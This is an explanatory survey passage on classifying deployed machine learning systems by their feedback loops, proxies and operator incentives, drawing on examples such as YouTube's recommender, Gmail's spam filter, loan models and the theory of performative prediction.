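# Classifying Deployed Machine Learning Systems by Feedback Loops and Incentives

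## What does it mean to classify a machine learning system by its effects?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Companies and public bodies use it to filter email, choose videos, rank search results, direct police patrols and pick out hospital patients for extra care. Engineers tend to classify these systems by technique, and regulators often by sector. Classifying them by their effects means grouping them by how their output changes the people and data they act on, whose interests they serve, and how intrusive they are.

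Two Google products, Gmail's spam filter and YouTube's video recommender, would be grouped together if classified by their technology but separated if classified by their effects. They rely on much the same technology, but the filter removes things people don't want, while the recommender gives them more to watch. The spam filter contains a Transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, according to Google's account in Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade*. In 2024 Google added a large language model trained on spam, malware and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) credits this model with blocking 20% more spam. YouTube's recommender now uses a language model as well. *PLUM* (He, Heldt et al., 2025) describes how engineers at Google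 DeepMind and YouTube further trained Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to suggest videos.

### The parts of a deployed system

A *model* is the part of a system that turns inputs into a prediction. According to *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022), Gmail's inputs include the sending machine's IP address, the sender's domain, whether the sender has proved its identity, and what users did with earlier mail. The *prediction* is that a message is probably spam. The *decision* is what Gmail does with the message, usually putting it in the spam folder. Google could use the same prediction to put a warning label on the message in the inbox instead, and then a mistake would harm the sender much less.

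A *deployed system* is the model together with the decisions, people and organisation that use its output. Only the deployed system has effects, so it is what we classify. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the system and chooses what it optimises. A *user* is a person who uses the system directly, and a *subject* is a person the system makes a prediction or decision about. A YouTube viewer is both user and subject. With Gmail, the user and the subject are often different people. Someone whose newsletter lands in a stranger's spam folder is a subject of the filter but may never have had a Gmail account. Kumaran wrote his explanation partly for senders like this, because retailers, nonprofits and political groups had been asking how the filter treats their mail.

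YouTube's recommender needs a closer look, because the remaining concepts all show up in how engineers train it. Each video gets a short sequence of codes that stand for its content, and videos that people often watch together get similar codes. The model takes in a viewer's recent watches and other details, and produces the codes of videos that the viewer is likely to click next. Other software then ranks these candidates. To train the model, engineers take clicks from YouTube's logs and adjust the model to make this quantity small:

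$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} r(u,v)\,\log P(s_t \mid h,\, s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})$$

Here $u$ is the viewer, $v$ is the video that the viewer clicked, and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are its codes. $P$ is the probability that the model gave to each code, given the viewer's history and situation $h$ and the codes before it. The term $r(u,v)$ is a reward that engineers designed by hand to express how good a click was, so a click with a high reward pulls the model harder. (Training is expensive, so in practice the team samples clicks according to their reward and then gives the sampled clicks equal weight.)

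*Retraining* means updating a model on newer data. The model described by He and colleagues trains on roughly 250 million examples a day. Many of the clicks in those examples must come from videos that YouTube recommended, since *On YouTube's recommendation system* (Goodrow, 2021) reports that recommendations drive more viewing than subscriptions or search do. The system's output therefore becomes part of its later training data. A *feedback loop* is a causal path like this one, from a system's output back to its own later inputs, training data or model.

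Gmail has feedback loops too. Users mark messages as spam or move them out of the spam folder, and Google trains the filter on what they do. Spammers also react, and Wen expects them to change their methods during a holiday season and Google to change its defences in response. Both products get incomplete feedback, because viewers cannot click a video they are never shown, and users can correct a misfiled email only if they look in the spam folder.

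The reward $r$ is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. YouTube has changed its proxies several times. Until 2012 it chose videos by the number of clicks they received, which YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared to suggesting a television programme because many people had briefly landed on the channel. YouTube then started using time watched, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people can watch for hours and regret it, so YouTube also began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time as "valued" only if viewers spend it on videos they give four or five stars. Viewers rate only some of what they watch, so another model predicts the missing ratings.

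Whether one recommender is better than another can depend on which proxy the operator cares about. When He and colleagues compared their new recommender with the older production model, viewers clicked on the new one's long-form suggestions 1.42 times as often. They watched each suggestion for 0.72 times as long, but got through a larger share of it.

The operator's interests also matter. YouTube told video makers in a post that it favoured watch time because longer viewing suggests happier viewers and creates more revenue for its partners. Both reasons may be sound, but an hour of viewing brings in advertising money whether or not the viewer is later glad they watched. Google has no comparable incentive to let scam emails reach an inbox.

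### Technique, sector and effect

Classifying systems by technique groups the spam filter with the recommender because both are Transformers trained on user behaviour. This helps an engineer who wants to know how such models tend to fail. Classifying by sector also groups them together, as consumer internet services, which helps a regulator whose legal powers cover only one industry. Neither classification would have changed when YouTube switched its recommender from optimising for clicks to optimising for watch time, even though the switch changed which videos people saw and which kinds made money.

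Sorting by effect can also group together systems that the other schemes separate. An essay from the Social Science Research Council discusses Chicago's predictive policing system alongside the ranking algorithm of Reddit, a discussion site, because both adjust to a changing world that they also influence.

Classifying systems by their effects is difficult because effects are hard to observe. An engineer can usually identify a system's technique from its documentation, but its effects depend on who runs it, what they optimise and how people respond. Often only the operator has the data needed to assess them. Effects also change over time, so a system can leave its class even if nobody changes the model's design.

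### Typologies, trees and lists

A *typology* sorts things into types by chosen characteristics. Hjørland's encyclopedia article *Classification* reports Alberto Marradi's distinction between a typology, which applies several criteria at the same time, and a taxonomy, which applies them one after another to produce a tree. In a taxonomy, the order of the criteria changes the result. If someone divides systems by sector and then by feedback loop, predictive policing goes under government and a hospital tool goes under health, which hides any similarity between their loops. If the loop comes first, the two systems may end up in the same branch.

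Hjørland illustrates a typology with an example from Kenneth Bailey, in which each label depends on both intelligence and motivation. A person who is intelligent and motivated is "successful", one who is intelligent but unmotivated is an underachiever, one who is motivated but unintelligent is an overachiever, and one who is neither probably fails.

A *faceted typology* makes this explicit. In the definitions New York City (2025) adopted to describe its own AI systems, a facet is a category of description, and facets combine to define a type. According to *Facet, facet analysis and the facet-analytic paradigm*, S. R. Ranganathan brought the word into library science, and his Colon system was the first classification to use facets this way. Most people now meet facets as search filters, a use Hudon describes in *Facet*. A shopper who picks a colour, a size and a price range is using three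 facets. If the facets have $n_1, n_2, \dots, n_k$ possible values, they define $n_1 \times n_2 \times \dots \times n_k$ types, so three facets with three values each give 27 types from nine descriptions.

Kwasnik (1999), in *The role of classification in knowledge representation*, points out that facets do not require complete knowledge of the material. This suits deployed systems, since an outsider may know a good deal about an operator's incentives but almost nothing about how often the operator retrains its model. A weakness of facets here is that they are unlikely to be independent. An operator that earns money from viewing time has a reason to build a feedback loop that lengthens it, so some combinations of incentive and loop will contain many systems and others almost none.

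A list of harms, such as discrimination, addiction and misinformation, includes a system only when something goes wrong. The same system may appear under several headings, with nothing to connect them to a common cause. A spam filter that works well would not appear at all, so the list could not help explain why it works well.

### The O'Reilly essay

In *When models are everywhere*, published on O'Reilly Radar on May 11, 2020, Hugo Bowne-Anderson and Mike Loukides proposed a typology of machine learning products based on their effects. They guessed that a reader deals with fifty to a hundred of these products a day. Their typology starts with three dimensions: the nature of the feedback loop, the alignment of incentives between stakeholders, and "creep factor". Incentives are aligned to the degree that what benefits the operator also benefits everyone else the system affects.

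They discussed the systems in running prose and drew up no grid. Arranged as one, their placements look like this:

| System | Path of the feedback loop | What the system measures | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | The individual viewer, leading to "filter bubbles" | Viewing time | Often misaligned between YouTube, advertisers and users |
| Facebook and Twitter | The user and the user's connections, leading to "echo chambers" | Shares and likes | No separate placement |
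| Google Search | Everybody who has seen a link | How long users stay away after clicking | Once aligned for basic facts, at least in theory |
| Predictive policing | More police, more reported crime, more police | Police reports | No placement |
| Hospital screening tool | More spending, more care | Spending on care | No placement |

Bowne-Anderson and Loukides compared YouTube to an automated school cafeteria, an analogy from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. A cafeteria that measured how long children stayed would fill their plates with fat, salt and sugar, and its owner could say that the children were getting what they wanted. Bowne-Anderson and Loukides thought that optimising for watch time had led YouTube to promote polarising conspiracy videos in the same way, without anyone at the company intending it. Goodrow disputes this and reports that total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and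 a half months when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos.

The essay examines Google Search most carefully. Search used to succeed by sending people to another site quickly, which suited the user, the advertiser and Google, at least when the user wanted a simple fact. The essay describes this changing as Google began to answer questions on its own pages. It also reports that alignment varied with the query. A search for Stitch Fix, a clothing service, returned an advertisement for Stitch Fix and another for a competitor above the ordinary link, so the company was paying to reach people who had already asked for it by name. If alignment can vary this much between searches, the product may not be the right unit to classify.

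The essay's comparison of policing with the hospital tool is only half convincing. The tool recommended special care less often for Black patients, because white patients spent more on health care and so appeared to be sicker. Bowne-Anderson and Loukides held that "the feedback loop is the same" as in policing, where officers sent to a neighbourhood record more crime there and the new records bring more officers. But the essay shows no such loop for the hospital. Spending is a poor proxy for illness on the first day a hospital uses the tool, before any loop has had time to run. The two cases certainly share a bad proxy, and the essay notes that YouTube's viewing time is another.

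The last column has gaps because the incentive axis, as Bowne-Anderson and Loukides drew it, has no place for a system's subjects. When they summed up the axis, they listed the stakeholders as model builders, users and advertisers. A predictive policing system has no advertisers, and the people with most at stake are the residents of heavily patrolled streets, who are subjects of the system rather than users.

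The essay calls its work a "first attempt" and sets no levels on any axis, so even well-described cases can be classified in more than one way. It puts YouTube's loop at the level of the individual, for example, but adds that society's wider use of videos determines which ones count as similar. YouTube may suggest jazz to a tennis fan because other tennis fans like jazz. A careful reader could therefore group YouTube with Google Search, as a loop that runs through everybody, and nothing in the essay would settle which classification is right.

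Creep factor gets the least attention. The opening paragraph lists it as a main dimension, but by the end it is among the dimensions still "to explore", along with "hackability" and how networked a model is (whether it is constantly online and retrained). Bowne-Anderson and Loukides come closest to discussing intrusiveness in a passage on personalised search, where people cannot tell what Google knows about them. They mention the spam filter once and never place it. It would have been an awkward case, because it processes private email, which sounds very intrusive, but takes up almost none of its users' attention. YouTube doesn't process private email but can take up a whole evening. A single creepiness score would have to weigh the use of private information against lost time, and they offer no way to do that.

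## What kinds of feedback loop can a deployed model create?

In the O'Reilly essay, Bowne-Anderson and Loukides sorted feedback loops by how many people they run through: one viewer, a viewer's connections, or everybody. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) defined five types of loop by which part of a system the output changes. Their work came from research on fairness. Engineers had found ways to stop a model from treating two groups unequally, but the corrections often worked less well after several rounds of decisions, and some eventually widened the gap.

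### From applicant to decision

A bank that uses machine learning to approve loans goes through every step in Pagan and colleagues' account. Someone applies, which is the *sampling* step, since applicants are only part of the population. The applicant has a real ability to repay, $\theta$, which nobody can measure directly. The bank sees *features*, $x$, such as a credit score. A model turns these into a prediction, $\hat{y}$, of how likely the applicant is to repay. The bank then makes a decision, $d$, usually to lend if the prediction is above a threshold. The borrower later repays or defaults, which is the *outcome*, $y$, and the bank can add the pair $(x, y)$ to the data it uses for retraining.

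In symbols, the steps are:

$$\text{population} \xrightarrow{\;s\;} i \xrightarrow{\;g\;} \theta \xrightarrow{\;r\;} x \xrightarrow{\;f\;} \hat{y} \xrightarrow{\;h\;} d \qquad\qquad \theta \xrightarrow{\;t\;} y$$

The letters above the arrows are functions. The function $s$ selects a person $i$, $g$ gives that person's real attributes, and $r$ gives the features that the bank can see. The model is $f$, the decision rule is $h$, and $t$ turns the attributes into an outcome. A feedback loop exists when a decision about one applicant changes $s$, $g$, $r$, $t$ or $f$ and the change affects later decisions. Each of these five functions has its own type of loop.

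### Five loops in one loan model

In a *sampling feedback loop*, the decision changes who turns up next time. If a bank rejects most applicants from one neighbourhood, their neighbours may stop applying. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that understand native speakers better than non-native speakers. When non-native speakers give up on the product, the company loses their speech as training data, so the model can get even worse for those who remain. The operator may not notice, because the users the model served worst have left.

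In an *individual feedback loop*, the decision changes the person's real attributes. A loan might let someone buy a car and take a better job, making them better able to repay the next loan. A news recommender has an individual loop if the articles it picks change a reader's political opinions.

In a *feature feedback loop*, the decision changes the data the system has about the person. For example, an approved borrower's credit score rises if they repay the loan and falls if they default, but a rejected applicant has no loan to repay or default on. Video recommenders also create feature loops. The time someone spends watching videos on a topic depends partly on how often the recommender offers them, so their viewing record changes even if their interests don't.

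In an *outcome feedback loop*, the decision changes the outcome that the model predicts. A bank may charge an applicant who looks risky a higher interest rate, and the higher payments then make default more likely. Pagan and colleagues describe a similar case in which a hospital gives painkillers instead of curative treatment to a patient predicted to die, and the patient may then die even though the treatment would have worked. The loop closes only if someone uses the outcome again, for example to retrain the model.

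In an *ML model feedback loop*, the decision changes the data that the model learns from. The bank can find out whether applicants repay only by lending to them, and an employer can find out how good candidates are only by hiring them. Retraining alone does not create this loop. If a credit bureau told the bank how every rejected applicant had done with other lenders, the bank could still retrain its model, but its decisions would no longer determine which applicants' outcomes the model learned from.

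All five loops can run in the same bank at once at different speeds. A high interest rate affects repayment of that same loan, while discouraged applicants are missing only from later rounds. The main practical difficulty with the classification is that it can be hard to tell which loops are present. When a borrower's score rises after a loan, the borrower may have become more creditworthy or may simply have a longer record. The bank's data would look the same either way, because the difference between an individual loop and a feature loop lies in $\theta$, the one quantity that nobody can measure.

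### Which biases the loops affect

"Bias" has several meanings in machine learning, and Pagan and colleagues link each loop to one of them. Sampling loops and ML model loops affect *representation bias*, where the data contains too few people from some part of the population. Individual loops affect *historical bias*, where the data describes people accurately but earlier unfair decisions have made their circumstances unequal. Feature loops and outcome loops affect *measurement bias*, where a proxy works worse for some groups than for others. Arrests, for example, are a poor proxy for crime if the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same offence.

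These biases need different remedies. A bank whose data has representation bias can lend to a few people it would normally reject and learn from the results. More data of this kind would do little to correct historical bias, because the data was already accurate.

In these terms, predictive policing has an ML model loop, while the hospital screening tool had measurement bias. The O'Reilly essay treated the two cases as the same loop.

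### People who respond on purpose

In an *adversarial feedback loop*, people change their behaviour to get a better decision, whereas the earlier loops can arise without anyone trying to influence the system. Pagan and colleagues stress that "adversarial" means only that the person's goals differ from the operator's, and doesn't imply malice. If a college publishes its admission rule, a student who becomes better prepared in response creates an adversarial individual loop, since $\theta$ has improved, while one who drills for the SAT, an American admissions test, without learning anything else creates an adversarial feature loop. Similarly, loan applicants may open several credit lines to improve their record. The study of these reactions is called strategic classification.

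People sometimes want to look like a high risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works on predictions that affect what they predict, describes a hospital that gives extra follow-up care to patients with a high risk of readmission. A patient who knows this might exaggerate their symptoms in the discharge interview.

An adversarial loop can also work against another loop in the same system. Pagan and colleagues discuss an inspector who has too many sites to cover. Incidents rise at the sites the inspector ignores and fall at the others in proportion to how much each is inspected. If patrols affect crime in this way, predictive policing has an adversarial individual loop that reduces real crime on patrolled streets and an ML model loop that increases recorded crime there. Police records alone would not separate the two effects.

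An early version of the classification paper listed no example of an adversarial ML model loop. The published version, for which Pagan and colleagues checked their types against 27 papers instead of 24, lists "algorithmic collective action", in which people coordinate to change the data they supply so that the retrained model does what they want. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, has since proposed such strategies for music streaming, where coordinated users could get fairer recommendations for emerging artists. The published paper still has no examples of adversarial sampling or outcome loops, though a boycott by applicants who want a lender to change its rules would seem to be an adversarial sampling loop.

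### A simulated video platform

Pagan and colleagues also simulated a video platform with 1,000 users and one video to recommend, to see what each loop does on its own. Each user's interest in the video, $\theta$, is a number between 0 and 1. In most runs it averages 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. The feature $x$ is the share of past relevant recommendations that the user clicked. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, uses $x$ to predict whether the user will click, and the platform recommends the video when the predicted probability is above one half. The model's inputs don't include the user's group. The platform retrains the model after every round.

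In the sampling run, users who don't get the recommendation leave the platform, and a new user replaces each one. On the assumption that people attract others like themselves, the chance that a new user belongs to group 1 equals group 1's current share of users. Group 2 shrinks from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps and then stays at about that size. The groups started out almost equal in size, so the loop created the imbalance rather than merely amplifying an existing one.

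The rule that users leave after a single missed recommendation probably explains most of this result, and few real viewers are likely to quit that quickly. If interest follows a bell curve with the simulation's standard deviation of 0.15, about 9% of group 2 and 91% of group 1 have an interest above one half. Only these users would stay for long. Even if newcomers came equally from both groups, group 2 would end up as roughly 9% of the platform's users, close to the 8.9% in the simulation.

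In the individual run, recommendations change what people like. A user's new interest is a weighted average of their old interest and what the platform did:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \lambda d$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the platform recommends the video and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the recommendation. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a user who starts at 0.6 and keeps getting the recommendation reaches 0.86 after ten rounds, while a user who starts at 0.4 and never gets it falls to 0.14. The two groups move apart, so historical bias grows. Half of this effect comes from assuming that people lose interest in videos the platform does not recommend. If their interest stayed the same instead, users who started below one half would stay where they were.

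In the feature run, both groups have the same average interest, 0.5, but the platform initially underestimates group 2's average interest by 0.2. After 50,000 steps, this measurement bias has almost disappeared because new clicks give accurate information about people's interests and gradually outweigh the inaccurate starting record. This correction requires clicks to be accurate and to keep arriving from the users whose interest the platform underestimated.

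In the ML model run, that information is scarce. The model is first trained on random noise, and after that it learns only from users who got the recommendation. Its errors soon approach zero for group 1 but last much longer for group 2. The group 2 errors shrink only because noise occasionally pushes a user from that group above the threshold, and the model can then learn from that user.

In the outcome run, recommending the video raises the probability of a click by 20% and not recommending it lowers the probability by 20%. The model starts unbiased, but its predictions settle at about 0.2 above real interest for group 1 and 0.2 below it for group 2. It still predicts clicks well, so an operator who tested it against clicks would find nothing wrong, even though some users would keep getting a video they had little interest in.

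Each run contains only one loop, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when several loops interact, as they can in lending. It does show that the type of loop doesn't determine whether the result is good or bad. The feature loop removed a bias because the new data was better than the old, but a feature loop with worse data could presumably add one.

### Feedback from the wider world

The pipeline includes the bank and its applicants but not the rest of the economy. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) includes the surrounding world in its classification. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward over time. It divides feedback into three types: control, behavioural and exogenous.

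An ordinary thermostat has *control feedback*. It measures the temperature, turns the furnace on or off, and measures again. Its rule for choosing actions stays the same. A smart thermostat may also check how steady it has kept the temperature and change how quickly it turns on the furnace. This is *behavioural feedback*, because experience changes the rule. *Exogenous feedback* is a change in the wider domain that the thermostat does not model. If enough homes install smart thermostats, people's idea of a comfortable temperature may change, and so may a region's demand for electricity.

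Gilbert and colleagues also imagine an app that starts playing a video as soon as the user opens it. A programmer could write a fixed rule that picks recent videos on whichever topic the user most often watches to the end. The app would have control feedback, because its choices depend on how the user reacted to earlier ones. It would never try new topics and might bore the user. An app that learns its own rule, by trying videos and measuring watch time, has behavioural feedback as well. Exogenous feedback begins when video makers notice what the app promotes and turn to outrage and conspiracy theories to get attention.

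The five-loop classification would miss these video makers, because its pipeline includes only the people the system makes decisions about. But control feedback is a much broader category than any of the five loops. It covers both a recommendation that changes a viewer's interests and one that changes only their viewing record, because in either case the app reacts to a new situation.

Whether feedback counts as exogenous depends on what the engineers chose to model. Some researchers have tried to build recommenders that plan further ahead and consider whether video makers stay on the platform. In such a system, video makers' reactions would count as behavioural feedback, even if the video makers behaved exactly as before. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues think that designers can never build a system that accounts for all of these effects, because it would have to observe too much and plan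 too far ahead (*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

The word "exogenous" can also be confusing. Fybish and Susnjak use it for changes the model did not cause, such as an ageing population, and call changes the model did cause "endogenous". In their terms, the video makers' turn to outrage is endogenous.

### Keeping a record of feedback

Exogenous feedback arises only after launch, so operators cannot document it in advance. Gilbert and colleagues therefore propose *Reward Reports*, documents that an operator keeps updating for as long as it runs the system. Earlier documentation, such as model cards, describes a particular model at one point in time. A Reward Report has six sections, covering the basic details of the system, what it optimises and why, whom it affects, how engineers built it, how they tested it, and how they will maintain it. The last section also logs every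 change and the reason for it.

Gilbert and colleagues' main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Its control feedback is the language model responding to the conversation so far. Its behavioural feedback comes from users, who can flag bad replies for Meta to use in later updates. Meta also planned to release data about the chatbot so that outside researchers could find ways to make future systems safer, which they count as constructive exogenous feedback. The report raises questions such as how often Meta will retrain the model and what outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline.

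An outsider would need answers like these to classify a system by its feedback loops, and the scheme's weakness is that they have to come from the operator. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the BlenderBot report with help from the chatbot's designers, and the earlier white paper recommended making Reward Reports part of external oversight in safety-critical fields.

### Loops between systems

Models can also affect each other. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes direct feedback loops from hidden ones. In a *direct* loop, a model influences which data it will later learn from, much the same as in an ML model loop. In a *hidden* loop, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. If engineers improve the product system, users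 click differently on the reviews, and the review system changes in response.

For direct loops, Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to the model's decisions or keeping part of the data free of its influence. In the simulated video platform, noise happened to provide that randomness and let the model learn about group 2. Hidden loops are harder to deal with because nobody may know that the two systems are connected. Within a company, one team may start using another team's predictions as an input without telling anyone. Hidden loops can also connect separate companies, as when two investment firms use models to predict share prices and a bug in one firm's model changes what the other firm buys. Both kinds of loop are harder to detect when the models update rarely, because the effects build up slowly.

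The distinction between direct and hidden loops now also applies to generative AI. According to *Social Physics* (2026), feedback loops can, in extreme cases, cause generative models to collapse. The loop is direct when a company trains a model on text generated by its own earlier model, and hidden when two companies' models are trained on each other's text from the web. Neither company can stop a hidden loop by managing only its own data.

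### One viewer or everybody

*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) also sorts effects by reach. It reviewed 144 articles and recorded whether each one measured effects on individual people, on items such as videos or products, on the model, or on the system as a whole. This helps separate two terms that researchers often use interchangeably. A "filter bubble" is an effect on an individual, who sees things that match their existing preferences, while an "echo chamber" is an effect on the system, in which a group reinforces its members' opinions.

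Thorburn, in *From filter bubbles, echo chambers, and rabbit holes to feedback loops*, goes further and argues that researchers should stop basing their work on these terms, because the evidence for them is mixed and almost every paper defines them differently. He proposes instead studying the loops between what people engage with, what the platform shows them and what they think. These correspond closely to $y$, $d$ and $\theta$ in the pipeline, so his proposal amounts to sorting loops by their path.

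Reach still matters, because a recommender can have opposite effects on individuals and on the population. *Social Physics* describes a "diversity paradox", in which each person's choices become more varied while the choices of the whole population become less varied. Suppose ten people each listen to a different band, and a recommender leads them all to listen to the same three bands. Each person now hears three bands instead of one, but the number of bands with any listeners has fallen from ten to three.

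Reach also affects how well an experiment works. When a platform tests a new recommender on half its users and compares them with the other half, the first group's choices may also affect the second group, as Pappalardo and colleagues point out. This is a smaller problem for a loop that stays within one person's viewing history than for one that runs through a social network.

Using reach and path together also makes YouTube easier to classify. It could fit either the individual class or the class for everybody in the O'Reilly essay because it has two loops. A viewer's history affects that viewer's next recommendations, which is a feature loop through one person. All viewers' clicks train a shared model, which is an ML model loop through everybody. It therefore makes more sense to classify each loop first and then describe a product by the loops it contains.

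| Scheme | Separates | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| Five loops, by the part that the decision changes | A viewer whose interests change and a viewer whose record changes | A loop through one viewer and a loop through millions |
| Control, behavioural and exogenous feedback | A thermostat with a fixed rule and a thermostat that learns | Changed interests and changed records |
| Direct and hidden loops | A model that shapes its own training data and two models that affect each other | Two systems on one web page and the trading models of rival firms |
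| Reach: one user, a network, everyone | One viewer's history and the clicks of all viewers | A fixed model and a model that retrains |

None of these schemes sorts loops by speed. Television executives also watched what audiences liked and made more of it, as the O'Reilly essay notes, but without clicks, tracking or constant online experiments, they could not find out immediately. The schemes also don't distinguish loops that make the predicted outcome more common from loops that make it rarer. Fybish and Susnjak keep the five loops and add this distinction as a separate property, calling the first kind self-fulfilling and the second self-negating.

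## When does a feedback loop grow, settle or cancel itself?

The words "positive" and "negative" have two meanings when applied to feedback loops. In systems theory, the mathematics of how connected things change over time, a positive loop amplifies a change and a negative loop dampens it. Elsewhere, "positive" often means good and "negative" bad. Pagan and colleagues mention a case where the meanings conflict. Going to prison makes it harder to get financial services, which makes people more likely to reoffend. Some researchers call this loop negative because the result is bad, but a systems theorist would call it positive because it reinforces itself.

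Pagan and colleagues suggest asking instead whether a loop is stable. A *stable loop* converges to a fixed point, while an unstable one oscillates or keeps growing. An amplifying loop can be stable if something limits it, as when a rumour stops spreading because everyone has heard it. A dampening loop can be unstable if it overcorrects, as when someone in a shower keeps turning the tap too far and the water alternates between scalding and freezing.

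A feedback loop can settle at a bad outcome. On the simulated video platform, group 2 shrank from half of the users to about 9% and stayed there.

### A forecast that changes the crowd

Suppose a website predicts attendance at a weekly street festival. If it predicted that nobody would come, 10,000 people would turn up anyway. Each extra thousand people in the forecast changes the real attendance by $\varepsilon$ thousand. The website then uses each week's attendance as its forecast for the next week:

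$$\theta_{t+1} = 10 + \varepsilon\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the forecast for week $t$, in thousands. (From here on, $\theta$ describes the model, not a person's real ability as it did in the loan example.) If the first forecast is 10, the next few depend on $\varepsilon$ like this:

| Week | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = -0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
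| 1 | 15 | 5 | 22 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 6.9 | 74.4 |
| Long run | 20 | 6.7 | Grows without limit |

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a big forecast attracts people, but each increase is half the size of the one before. With $\varepsilon = -0.5$, people stay away to avoid the crowds, and the forecast swings above and below its final value by less each time. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, each increase is bigger than the last. A real festival would eventually run out of people to attract, a limit that the equation leaves out.

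The fixed point is $\theta^* = 10/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the distance from it after $t$ weeks is:

$$\theta_t - \theta^* = \varepsilon^t(\theta_0 - \theta^*)$$

This shrinks to zero only if $\varepsilon$ is between $-1$ and 1, so the size of $\varepsilon$ determines whether the loop settles. At $-1$, the forecast alternates between 10 and 0 forever. The sign of $\varepsilon$ determines whether the forecast reinforces or counteracts itself. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this linear system has positive feedback and settles, which contradicts Pagan and colleagues' claim that positive feedback is guaranteed to make a linear system unstable.

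### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of forecasts like this. A prediction is *performative* if it changes the distribution of the data it is meant to predict. For example, traffic forecasts affect which roads drivers take, and share price predictions affect what traders buy.

Their main tool is the *distribution map*, $D(\theta)$. It gives the distribution of data that would result if the operator deployed a model with parameters $\theta$. A loss function, $\ell(z;\theta)$, measures how wrong that model is about a piece of data $z$. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

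$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Changing $\theta$ changes both the predictions and the data, but ordinary training treats the existing data as fixed and looks for the model that fits it best.

A *performatively stable* model is the best model for the data that it produces, so an operator who retrains it gets the same model back. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models:

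$$\theta_{\mathrm{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\mathrm{stable}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big] \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

The stable and optimal models can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. A feature $x$ is either 1 or $-1$, the model predicts that the chance of heads is $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, and the real chance is $\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$. Retraining settles at $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, but the optimal value is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2 and $x$ is 1, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. It still has a lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), because its exaggerated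 prediction makes the coin more predictable.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map, meaning how far the data distribution can move when the model changes by a given amount. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss function. A sharply curved loss has a clear minimum, so a small change in the data can't move the best model very far. $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes.

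Under this condition there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For the festival, with half the squared error as the loss, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1 and the sensitivity is the magnitude of $\varepsilon$, so the theorem gives the same condition as before. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) still uses this threshold.

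Operators would find the condition hard to check because they seldom know how the data would respond to a model they haven't deployed. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge above the threshold, but some loops above it will still settle, so failing the condition doesn't prove that a loop is unstable.

The theorem also excludes many systems that make decisions with a sharp cutoff. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0, and no stable model exists. The theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This would be false for a bank whose past rejections had discouraged people from applying.

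If retraining converges, the stable model may be close to the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ is how steeply the loss can change with the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any available model, even if it has little effect on the data. The two results are consistent because the bound can be larger than the distance between any two available models.

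### Calibrated forecasts can be bad

Social scientists worried about these problems long before machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people react to public forecasts and make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts can affect events and still be right on average, but they didn't give an efficient way to find such forecasts.

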